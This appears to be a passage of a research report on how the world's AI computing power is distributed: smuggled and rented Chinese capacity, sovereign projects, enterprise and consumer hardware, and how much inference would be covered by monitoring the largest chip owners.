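The diversion model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e. At the model's middle detection rate of 25%, this implies that roughly half of the allegedly diverted computing power arrived. If that share stays the same, the estimate falls to about 165,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and rises to about 1.3 million at 10%. The evidence for the detection rate is thin, since Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%.

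Epoch AI bases its resale estimate on vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal and vendors advertise. It multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000). In the middle of both ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year, and a few very large vendors could raise the total a lot. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor, which brings the estimate for the two years to about 700,000 H100e.

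The final estimate is a weighted average of random draws from the two models. Averaging narrows the interval, but this is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment.

Other estimates are similar but share much of the method. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's resale model builds on that work. ChinaTalk used the same figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e. News of the Supermicro case alone raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

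Two other kinds of evidence at least confirm that the trade is large. CNAS (2025), a think tank report, found 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it calls the data patchy. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e.

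The 20 million H100e sold already include the smuggled chips, but they are listed under the wrong owner. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia never credited them to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they are among the 3.4 million H100e held by "everyone else". Moving the median estimate of smuggled chips to China cuts that group to about 2.7 million, and moving the upper estimate cuts it nearly in half.

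### Huawei's chips and rated performance

Huawei's output is the largest uncertainty in the official Chinese figure. Outside estimates of its 2025 output differ more than threefold, and Epoch AI uses one near the top. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but says this may be wrong. Using the lowest estimate would reduce the official Chinese figure from 1.1 million H100e to about 0.75 million, a little under 4% of the world total.

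Chinese chips may also be slower in practice than their specifications suggest. By rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, but Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. ChinaTalk considers their real performance an open question until someone tests Huawei systems independently. Similarly, AMD's MI300X has a higher rated speed than Nvidia's H100, but SemiAnalysis found it less useful for training large models.

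The H100e can also understate inference capacity. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the chip has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and Pilz and colleagues note that it matches the H100 on some inference work. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that work would add almost 1.3 million H100e to China's capacity, more than its entire official holdings by the usual measure.

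Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, subject to checks on the customer and the use. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100e through such rentals, with a 90% range of 0.6 million to 1.8 million. It assigned a range of sizes to each known cluster, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in South-East Asia.

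ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it has not put such a rule into force.

The article doubts that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems wrong, since a training run mostly moves data between chips in the same building. One reader commented that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the more serious obstacle, and these would hinder some inference too.

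The next table adds up the separate estimates for the end of 2025. The row for other Chinese makers covers companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Hygon. The world sales total leaves out most of these companies' chips.

| | H100e | Equal to this share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases and Huawei chips | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) | 3% |
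| Other Chinese makers' chips | 0.2 million | 1% |
| **In mainland China** | **about 2.0 million** | **10%** |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 5% |
| **Available to Chinese companies** | **about 3.0 million** | **15%** |

The subtotal matches the 10% that Epoch AI derives from customs and production data. The last row equals the share in the supercomputer dataset only by coincidence, because the dataset doesn't count any chips outside China as Chinese.

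ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). A colleague who worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare results until both had finished, but the ranges are wide enough that the match may be luck. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far below the 1.8 million ChinaTalk counts inside China.

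Legal sales could change these numbers faster than smuggling does. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Trump administration announced plans in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. By the following month, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered about two million H200s, enough to double the capacity in mainland China.

### Sovereign AI projects

About 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. If that share applied at the end of 2025, it amounted to 3.6 million H100e. This includes roughly 1 million H100e in sovereign AI projects, which governments promote but companies mostly own.

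Nvidia says that demand for "sovereign AI" comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, though Epoch AI calls the label a marketing term without a clear definition. Saudi Arabia is not on Nvidia's list, despite HUMAIN's very large plans there, so most of the chips for the Gulf had probably not shipped.

Chips aren't always in the customer's country. Megaspeed is based in Singapore, but its data centres are in Malaysia. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers and smaller Asian clouds, so some of the hardware that Nvidia sold to Singaporean customers could be counted in both the sovereign AI figure and the smuggling estimate. Some of the capacity that Chinese companies rent in South-East Asia could also belong to a sovereign project or an American cloud. So the 1 million H100e of sovereign AI, the 1 million that Chinese companies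 rent abroad and the 1.2 million or more that American companies own in other countries can't be added up to explain the 3.6 million.

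## How much capacity do enterprises and public institutions run for themselves?

Epoch AI could not assign an owner to about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2025. Neoclouds may hold most of that quarter. Companies that buy chips for their own use, universities and national laboratories share the rest, and nobody publishes how much each has. According to Epoch AI, enterprises and smaller AI companies buy their own chips for reasons such as greater control or data privacy.

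Outsiders know less about the capacity that enterprises and public institutions run for themselves than about any other data-centre capacity. A bank that runs models for its own staff earns no rental revenue from its chips, so analysts can't check an estimate against its accounts as they can for CoreWeave. The bank also usually buys through a server maker that doesn't publish its customers' names.

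Its machines are also too small to appear in most public records. A server with eight H100s needs about 12 kilowatts (kW) of IT power, and data centres in the European Union have to report only if they have at least 500 kW. The supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues starts at about 2,000 H100e, or 250 such servers.

### Typical sizes and prices

According to Deloitte, a company can spend $300,000 to $500,000 on a server with about eight GPUs, $3 million to $5 million on a rack with up to 72, or tens of millions on several racks. The table assumes H100s in the server and GB200 systems in the racks, and estimates the price of thirty racks by scaling up the price of one.

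| Purchase | GPUs | H100e | Price | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server | 8 | 8 | $0.3–0.5m | 12 kW |
| One rack | 72 | 182 | $3–5m | 150 kW |
| Ten racks | 720 | 1,820 | $30–50m | 1.5 MW |
| Thirty racks | 2,160 | 5,470 | $90–150m | 4.5 MW |

A few companies own far more than this. Tesla's 120,000 H100e equal about 660 racks.

Computing power costs much less per unit in larger purchases. At the middle prices, an H100e costs $50,000 in the small server and about $22,000 in the rack. The rack figure is the better one for 2026 purchases, and it is close to Epoch AI's estimate that GB200 racks typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU with networking, or $20,000 per H100e.

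### Subtracting the other owners

One way to estimate what enterprises and public institutions own is to take the 3.4 million H100e that belonged to "everyone else" at the end of 2025 and subtract the holdings of groups that have been estimated separately.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Everyone else | 3.4 million |
| Smuggled into China | −0.66 million |
| Nvidia's "sovereign AI" sales in 2025 | −1.0 million |
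| The 15 largest neoclouds in the US and Europe after CoreWeave, at most | −0.85 million |
| **Left over** | **about 0.9 million** |

The remainder is 4% to 5% of the 20 million H100e sold by then. Enterprises and public institutions could own less than that, because the remainder includes chips held by smaller neoclouds and those in other regions. They could also own more, because some European neoclouds are probably in both the sovereign AI row and the neocloud row, in which case their chips would have been subtracted twice.

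The range is wider if we assume neoclouds own between a third and three-quarters of the 3.4 million. Subtracting their share and the smuggled chips leaves between 0.2 million and 1.6 million H100e.

### Nvidia's customer categories

Since early 2026 Nvidia has split its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise", or ACIE. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said ACIE covers sovereign customers, regional neoclouds, enterprise edge sites and air-gapped data centres. Edge sites are small installations close to where a company works, and air-gapped data centres have no connection to outside networks.

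Nvidia recast its past figures when it introduced the split, then moved some revenue between the two categories a quarter later. The table compares its first and second versions of the figures for fiscal 2026, the year to January 2026.

| Fiscal 2026 revenue | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $105.6bn (55%) | $123.8bn (64%) |
| ACIE | $88.1bn (45%) | $70.0bn (36%) |

The change moved $18 billion from ACIE to Hyperscale and raised Hyperscale's share for the quarter to January 2026 from 54% to 68%, well above the share of the five hyperscalers.

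Neither version separates enterprises from AI clouds, but the growth in AI cloud revenue gives a rough minimum for sales to ACIE's other customers. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reports that AI cloud revenue within ACIE more than tripled in the year to April 2026. On the first version's figures, total ACIE revenue grew by $15.9 billion, from $21.5 billion to $37.4 billion. If sales to the other customers didn't fall, AI clouds accounted for at most $7.9 billion of the earlier quarter, since tripling from $8 billion would have added $16 billion. The other customers therefore accounted for at least $13.6 billion.

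Chinese purchases weaken this result. The earlier quarter was the last before the H20 restrictions took full effect, and H20 sales brought in roughly $5 billion. If Nvidia counted all of that as ACIE, other ACIE sales did fall. Excluding the H20 lowers the minimum to about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. At $20,000 per H100e, that buys 1.2 million H100e a year. Some of this capacity went to governments, and some may have gone to sovereign projects that Nvidia doesn't class as AI clouds.

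Nvidia gave no enterprise share for the quarter to October 2026 either.

### Server makers' sales

Most enterprises buy Nvidia's chips inside servers from companies such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Supermicro. Dell (2026) reported $22.0 billion of revenue from AI servers in the quarter to 30 October 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. CNA's *Dell lifts annual forecasts after record quarter on surging AI server demand* reports that Dell expects $78 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $74 billion.

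Dell's total is a poor measure of enterprise demand, because cloud providers buy the same servers and Dell doesn't publish the split. Its backlog of AI orders suggests that most of the money comes from buyers who want many racks each. Dell booked $60.2 billion of new orders during the quarter and ended it with $132.3 billion unfilled. More than 7,500 customers were using its "AI Factories", bundles of servers, storage, networking and software. If 7,500 customers had each ordered a full rack at $4 million, the orders would come to $30 billion, less than a quarter of the backlog.

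Dell also says it vets each order for the customer's access to capital, land and power. A company adding a server to an existing room doesn't need land, so the remark fits clouds and other data centre builders much better than ordinary enterprises.

The number of customers is a better guide to how much capacity smaller buyers own. 7,500 customers would own 60,000 H100e with one eight-H100 server each, or about 1.4 million with one GB200 rack each. The total for Dell's ordinary enterprise customers is probably between the two, which excludes customers of HPE and Supermicro.

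### Deloitte's $50 billion

Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that the market for on-premises enterprise systems would be worth over $50 billion in 2026. It doesn't explain how it reached the number or cite a source.

At $22,000 per H100e, $50 billion buys about 2.3 million H100e. Deloitte's range of rack prices gives 1.8 million to 3.0 million. If enterprises bought only eight-H100 servers, the range would be 0.8 million to 1.3 million. A range of 0.8 million to 3.0 million covers both kinds of purchase, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the $50 billion.

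The forecast could be too low. Deloitte expected the chips in AI data centres to cost $250 billion to $300 billion worldwide in 2026. Nvidia alone earned $272 billion from data centres in the nine months to late October, including networking, so the whole market has outgrown Deloitte's forecast, and the on-premises part may have too. But the $50 billion might include storage, software and support, which would leave less for chips.

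The figure is at least possible, given Dell's sales. If Dell had half of a $50 billion enterprise market, that would be $25 billion, or about a third of the $78 billion it expects in AI server revenue.

### A range for enterprises and public institutions

The estimates cover different periods, so they can't simply be averaged.

| Method | What it covers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting other owners | Owned at the end of 2025 | 0.9 million (0.2–1.6 million) |
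| Growth of Nvidia's ACIE revenue | A year's purchases at the early 2026 rate | at least 1.2 million |
| Dell's customer count | Bought from Dell by October 2026 | 0.06–1.4 million |
| Deloitte's forecast | Purchases in 2026 | 2.3 million (0.8–3.0 million) |

Adding three-quarters of Deloitte's 2026 purchases to the stock at the end of 2025 gives about 2.6 million H100e by the end of September 2026 (range 0.8 million to 3.9 million). That is 6% (range 2% to 9%) of the extrapolated 42 million H100e sold by then. The range is not a 90% interval, and the middle value depends on a forecast with no published method. The share at the end of 2025, 4% to 5%, is better supported.

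Only part of this capacity runs inference. Deloitte says that companies want on-premises systems especially for post-training. For chips outside the named companies, the world estimate uses an inference share of 30% to 80%. At that share, about 0.3 million to 0.7 million of the 0.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be for inference.

### Universities and national laboratories

Public research machines are easier to find than corporate ones, because governments announce them, but they are a small part of the total. Pilz and colleagues' dataset had only about 50,000 H100e for the whole European Union in March 2025, including companies' systems. Its conversion to H100e can understate a system's capacity by half, so 100,000 is a more cautious figure. The dataset probably overrepresents public machines, so it is unlikely to have missed many large ones.

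Their rated capacity is also a poor measure of how much inference they do. Epoch AI notes that the US national laboratories use large GPU clusters for traditional supercomputing as well as machine learning. Simulations of weather or materials usually need more precise numbers than the 8-bit ones used to calculate H100e, and a GPU running a simulation can't serve a language model at the same time.

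### What "on-premises" covers

Surveys of where companies run their models can't fill the gap, partly because respondents may count servers outside their own buildings as "on-premises". A company that installs its own servers in a colocation host's data centre controls the hardware and pays the host only for space and power. If a survey offers "cloud" and "on-premises" as the choices, the company will naturally pick "on-premises".

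That answer is correct for counting who controls the chips. It causes errors if an analyst uses it to work out where the chips are, or adds the result to a host's capacity, which counts the same servers twice. Some companies may also use "on-premises" for servers that a cloud provider reserves for them alone, and the provider's total already includes those chips.

A survey of this kind also counts companies rather than chips. A retailer with one server and a bank with thirty racks both count as on-premises users, although the bank has nearly 700 times as much computing power. Both would still count if they rented much more computing power from a cloud than they ran themselves.

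### What one small server can serve

One eight-GPU server can run a large open-weight model. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6 and the stored results of hundreds of conversations.

Epoch AI's modelled 400,000 output tokens per second for a GB200 rack, with answers of 1,000 tokens, gives a rough idea of the server's output. The number of people that one server can support then follows in three steps:

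- **Output.** The rack has 182 H100e and the server has 8, so the same efficiency would give 17,600 tokens per second. Halving that for the older Hopper chips leaves about 8,800.
- **Simultaneous answers.** At 35 tokens per second for each user, that is about 250 answers at a time.
- **Staff.** Suppose each employee asks 20 questions a day. Each answer takes 29 seconds to write, so an employee needs the server for just under 10 minutes, or 2% of an eight-hour day. Perfectly even demand would let 250 places serve about 12,400 employees. If the load averages 30% of capacity, because people ask at the same times of day, the number is about 3,700.

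The 35 tokens per second depends on speculative decoding. Eight H200s would take about 13 milliseconds to read all 500 gigabytes of weights at their rated bandwidth, and about 43 milliseconds at the 30% of rated bandwidth that Epoch AI found in real systems. At the slower speed, each user would get at most 23 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

Coding agents need far more capacity than chat. In the Artificial Analysis tests that Nvidia promoted, an H200 system supported 1.4 agents per GPU at an acceptable speed, or 11 on eight GPUs. A server that could answer a few thousand employees' questions could therefore run only about a dozen coding agents, at roughly $36,000 of hardware per agent. The comparison is approximate because the agent figure was measured and the chat figure was modelled. In the same tests, eight GPUs in a GB300 system supported 460 agents, but a small server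 probably wouldn't match that because it lacks the fast links that join all 72 GPUs in a rack.

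## How much could consumer devices add?

Consumer devices could do only a small fraction of the language-model work that the world's data centres can, even though the phones and computers people own have almost as much computing power by rated speed. A billion phones that each perform 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second would match the rated speed of 17.7 million H100s, close to the 20 million H100e of data-centre chips sold by the end of 2025. But a phone's rated speed is a poor guide to how fast it can run a language model.

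### How many devices can run a model

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimates that makers had shipped more than 500 million phones able to run generative AI models by the third quarter of 2025. It expected the total to pass a billion a year later. Its *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts these phones at 36% of shipments in 2025 and 45% of an expected 1.08 billion in 2026. Those shares imply a total of about 980 million by the end of September 2026, close to the earlier projection despite a memory shortage that is cutting phone sales. Nearly all of these phones should still be in use, because the first went on sale in late 2023 and owners now keep a phone for almost four years, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*.

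The number of gaming graphics cards is less certain. Peddie, in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, counts 12.5 million cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 and forecasts that 193 million will be in use in 2030. His firm's forecasts change a lot between editions. Peddie's forecast for 2029 was 152 million cards in *Global add-in board market* (2025) and 183 million in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*. A round 200 million is about four years of shipments at the current rate and leaves out the graphics chips built into laptops.

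MacTech (2026) reports Gartner's estimates that Apple sold 22.3 million Macs in 2024 and 24.8 million in 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Mac Shipments Grew 9% in Q1 2026, Outpacing Overall PC Market* (2026) gives 6.2 million for the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, Apple would have shipped about 65 million Macs from January 2024 through September 2026.

Gartner also forecast sales of "AI PCs", which have a built-in processor for neural networks (an NPU). According to I-Connect007's *Gartner Says AI PCs Will Represent 31% of Worldwide PC Market*, it expected 77.8 million in 2025 and 143 million in 2026, when they would be 55% of all PCs. Since that forecast, a memory shortage has begun, and the research firm IDC now expects PC shipments to fall by 11.3% in 2026. If AI PCs still made up 55% of the smaller market, about 132 million would ship that year. These figures imply that roughly 180 million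 AI PCs shipped between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Gartner's definition includes Macs, and about 135 million of the total were not Macs.

The next table multiplies the number of devices in each group by a typical speed. The speed for phones is that of Apple's iPhone 16 Pro, and the other speeds are assumptions based on makers' specifications.

| | Devices | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, each | H100e |
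|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1 billion | 35 | 17.7 million |
| Gaming graphics cards | 200 million | 150 | 15.2 million |
| AI PCs other than Macs | 135 million | 30 | 2.0 million |
| Macs | 65 million | 35 | 1.1 million |
| **Total** | **1.4 billion** | | **36 million** |

The total is a little below the extrapolated 42 million H100e of data-centre chips sold by the end of September 2026. It is also growing more slowly. At the same speeds, the phones and graphics cards shipped in a quarter add about 3 million H100e, compared with about 9 million from data-centre chips.

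The figure in the phone row is probably too high. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the NPUs in recent high-end phones at just over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A billion phones at that speed would equal 7.6 million H100s, and cheaper phones are slower.

### Memory size

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 20 billion weights needs 10 GB of memory, plus room for the data it stores as it processes the conversation. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB for everything it runs, and Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra has 12 GB. Phones can therefore run models of a few billion weights. Deloitte considers neural processing units (NPUs) powerful enough only for simple one-step requests, such as summarising an email.

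A graphics card with 16 GB of memory can hold the 20-billion-weight model. The best evidence on how many cards have that much is a monthly survey of users of Steam, an online shop for PC games. According to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, 25.9% of the players surveyed in July 2026 had cards with exactly 16 GB and 25.3% had cards with 8 GB. TechRadar puts the share with 16 GB or more at 36%.

The share with exactly 16 GB was only 6.8% in August 2025. Sales alone probably don't explain the jump. A year's shipments replace only about a quarter of all cards, so roughly four-fifths of the new ones would have needed 16 GB. PC Gamer reports that Valve, the company behind Steam, fixed an error in how the survey recorded memory. The newer figure should be more accurate, although Steam's users may own better cards than other people.

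If the 36% share applies to all 200 million cards, 72 million of them can run the 20-billion-weight model. These are the faster cards, and assuming each performs 250 trillion operations per second, they amount to 9.1 million H100e. On Macs and AI PCs, the model shares memory with everything else that is running. If one in five has enough to spare, those machines add about 0.6 million H100e.

### Memory bandwidth

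Memory bandwidth limits how fast a device writes an answer, as it does in a data centre. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and the processor does one multiplication and one addition per weight, so it does four operations per byte. Cai and colleagues measured a bandwidth of up to 60 GB per second in phones. A phone can therefore do at most 0.24 trillion operations per second while writing, less than 1% of its rated 35 trillion.

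Data-centre chips can serve hundreds of users' requests with each pass over a model's weights. A phone normally has one user, so each pass produces one token.

The NPU, the processor with the high rating, is poorly suited to writing answers. Cai and colleagues found that NPUs read prompts at more than 1,400 tokens per second but were slower than both the phone's main processor and its graphics processor at writing answers. The NPU fetched data from main memory at only 39.7 GB per second. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran one model with 1.5 billion weights on four devices and found that rated speed did not predict the results.

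| Device | Rated speed of its AI processor (trillion operations per second) | Tokens written per second, sustained |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, with a Hailo-10H NPU | 40 | 6.9 |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 45 | about 10 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | about 35 | 23.7 |
| Laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | not given | 131.7 |

The software on both phones used the graphics processor and left the NPU idle.

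### Battery, heat and hours

Phones have no fans, so they slow down to avoid overheating. The iPhone lost about 40% of its top speed within three answers, and the Galaxy lost about 15% over twenty. The laptop didn't overheat, but on battery its graphics chip drew only about 34 of a possible 75 watts. Twenty answers took about five and a half minutes and used 12% of the charge, so a full battery would last about 45 minutes.

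Pooling devices would therefore mean using them when they are plugged in and their owners don't need them, which for phones is mostly at night. Eight hours a day is a generous assumption. Owners who run models only for themselves need far less time. Someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets 1,000-token answers at the iPhone's sustained speed runs the model for 14 minutes, or 1% of the day.

### What is left

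The table applies these limits in turn. It assumes that there are eight prompt tokens for every token written, as in the earlier estimate of world traffic, and that an H100 in a data centre reaches 65% of its rated speed. For graphics cards, it assumes a bandwidth of 600 GB per second and 65% of rated performance. The laptop in the tests supports using 65% for graphics cards, since it wrote tokens at no more than 69% of the speed its bandwidth would theoretically allow.

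| H100e | Phones | Gaming cards | Macs and AI PCs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated arithmetic | 17.7 million | 15.2 million | 3.2 million | 36 million |
| Can hold 20 billion weights | 0 | 9.1 million | 0.6 million | 9.7 million |
| One user at a time | 0 | 0.73 million | 0.10 million | 0.83 million |
| Eight hours a day | 0 | 0.24 million | 0.03 million | 0.28 million |

Phones are excluded at the second step, but they can still run small models. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, a phone that generates text at the iPhone's sustained speed and processes prompts at 1,400 tokens per second does about 0.56 trillion operations per second. A billion such phones would do the work of 440,000 H100s, or 150,000 if each phone ran for eight hours a day.

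The upper estimate of usable capacity is therefore about 0.4 million H100e. Even the lower estimate, about 13,000 H100e, assumes that every owner of a suitable device uses a local model for about 15 minutes every day. The estimates equal 0.1% to 2.5% of the 16.5 million H100e that were probably running inference in data centres at the end of September 2026.

Graphics cards could do more if they handled many requests at once, as data-centre chips do. If all 72 million did so for eight hours a day, at the same 65% of rated speed, they would match about 3 million H100s. Their owners would have to leave them running to serve strangers' requests and pay for the electricity. If one owner in ten agreed, the cards would match about 0.3 million H100s, which is within the range above.

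### Joining devices over home networks

Pooling is easy when each machine holds a complete model, because the network has to carry only text. It is much harder when a model is too large for one machine. The 500 GB of weights in Kimi K2.6 would need sixteen 32 GB cards, and every token would have to pass through all sixteen in turn. If each connection between homes took 30 milliseconds, the group could generate only about two tokens per second for one user, before counting computing time.

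Long prompts cause longer delays. If each machine passes on 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, an 8,000-token prompt becomes 112 MB of data, which takes 45 seconds to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. The user would wait at least that long for the first word.

Volunteers have tried this with Petals, a system that Borzunov and colleagues presented in 2022. Each participant's machine holds a few layers of the model, and the user's computer sends intermediate results from one machine to the next. On consumer graphics cards, Petals generated about one token per second with BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model. The developers later claimed up to six per second with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. These speeds are usable for short questions if the user is patient, but they are far below the 35 tokens per second that Epoch AI took as its minimum for data centres.

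### One card, one desktop and an H100

The best consumer hardware comes much closer to an H100 than the average device does. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. Apple's Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip launched in 2025 with up to 512 GB. The speeds below are upper limits for one user, calculated by dividing each device's memory bandwidth by the 16 GB that a 32-billion-weight model occupies at 4 bits per weight. Real speeds are lower.

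| | H100 | RTX 5090 | Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB | up to 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 TB/s | 0.82 TB/s |
| Most tokens per second, 32-billion-weight model | 209 | 112 | 51 |
| Units needed to hold Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 16 | 1 |

For a single user, the gaming card is about half as fast as the H100. Nvidia rates it at 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.42 H100e, and Epoch AI puts its price under $2,500. That is less than $6,000 per H100e, compared with about $20,000 per H100e for a GB200 rack. The H100's lead grows when it serves many people at once, because it has more memory for their stored conversations and more than twice the arithmetic speed.

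Consumer hardware is also fairly close to data-center hardware in energy efficiency. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compares the same models on an Apple M4 Max, a laptop and desktop chip, and Nvidia's B200, a data-center chip. With Qwen3-32B, the B200 achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt. Measured by energy, which also reflects how long each answer takes, it was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient.

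### Which models fit, and how far they trail

Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its comparison ends in August 2025, when the small models it considered included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with about 30 billion weights. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

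Large-memory laptops can run bigger models. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the best open-weight model that fit on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on Artificial Analysis's index in May 2024, and the best in May 2026 scored 47. The later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only because its weights are stored at about 2 bits each, which can make its answers worse than the full version's.

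The strongest open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but most are far too large for a gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for judging furniture assembly from photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

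In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in about 18 months. Osman is an optimist who promotes running AI on one's own hardware. If he is right, and GLM 5.2 is about four months behind the closed models, a gaming card will reach today's frontier in a little under two years. That lag is much longer than Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months. Small models may do better on benchmarks than in the work Osman has in mind, which includes running agents.

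### How much people use them

Counterpoint Research found a "clear gap" between the number of phones that can run generative AI features and the number whose owners use them regularly. It also found that writing is the leading use of generative AI on phones. Many of these features run in the cloud instead of on the phone. Google's Gemini models power Apple's rebuilt Siri and AI features on the phones that the main Chinese makers sell overseas, and phone makers are still moving features from the cloud to the device. Another 250 million older phones received limited AI features through software updates, but the full set needs newer chips and more memory.

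Nobody appears to publish the number of tokens that consumer devices produce. Download counts for open-weight models are a poor substitute, because a person may download a model once and use it for a year, or never open it. Deloitte predicts that almost all AI computing in 2026 will happen in data centres or on companies' own servers, and that phones and PCs will play a bigger part only later.

Nvidia's sales are consistent with that prediction. TweakTown reports revenue of $89.0 billion from data centres and $7.2 billion from "edge computing" in the quarter to July 2026. PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming* lists PCs, games consoles, workstations, robots and cars under edge computing, so gaming cards brought in at most about 8% as much as data centres.

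## How much inference would be covered by monitoring the largest providers?

Coverage is the share of all inference capacity that the monitored parties hold. An agreement could cover all of it by monitoring every owner of AI chips, but it would have to find thousands of owners. Monitoring only the largest owners would be much easier, and the coverage would depend on how much computing power they own and whether their chips run more or less inference than everyone else's.

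If *c* is an owner's share of the world's AI computing power and *f* is the share of its own computing power that runs inference, then:

- coverage = sum of *c* × *f* over monitored owners ÷ sum of *c* × *f* over all owners

### Adding owners one at a time

If *f* were the same for every owner, it would cancel out, and coverage would equal the monitored owners' share of computing power. The table assumes this and adds owners one at a time, starting with the largest, using data for the end of 2025, the last quarter in Epoch AI's breakdown.

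| Monitored owners | H100e, cumulative | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| + Microsoft | 8.2 million | 41% |
| + Meta | 10.5 million | 52% |
| + Amazon | 12.7 million | 63% |
| + Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% |
| + CoreWeave | 15.1 million | 75% |
| + xAI | 15.6 million | 78% |
| + all recorded Chinese owners | 16.7 million | 83% |
| + everyone else | 20 million | 100% |

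The step from adding Oracle looks larger than the 1.1 million H100e it owned because the total for the five hyperscalers includes about 0.4 million H100e that are missing from the rough figures for individual companies.

The first five companies add an average of 14 percentage points each to coverage, and the next two add 3 to 4 each. Further companies add little. The 15 largest neoclouds in the United States and Europe after CoreWeave had less than 0.85 million H100e between them, so monitoring all 15 would add at most 4 points. Tesla would add 0.6. The step for China combines all of the country's official buyers, and an agreement would need the Chinese government's help to monitor them.

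The largest companies' combined share barely changed in 2026. The hyperscalers owned about 69% of the 42 million H100e sold by the end of September, CoreWeave owned about 4%, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, owned 3% to 4%. Together, the same seven companies owned about 77%.

### Correcting for inference

Two examples show how much the inference shares matter. In both, the monitored companies own 71% of computing power.

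- **Others run more inference.** If half of the monitored chips and 90% of the others run inference, the monitored part is 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.355 and the rest is 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.261. Coverage is 0.355 ÷ 0.616, or 58%.
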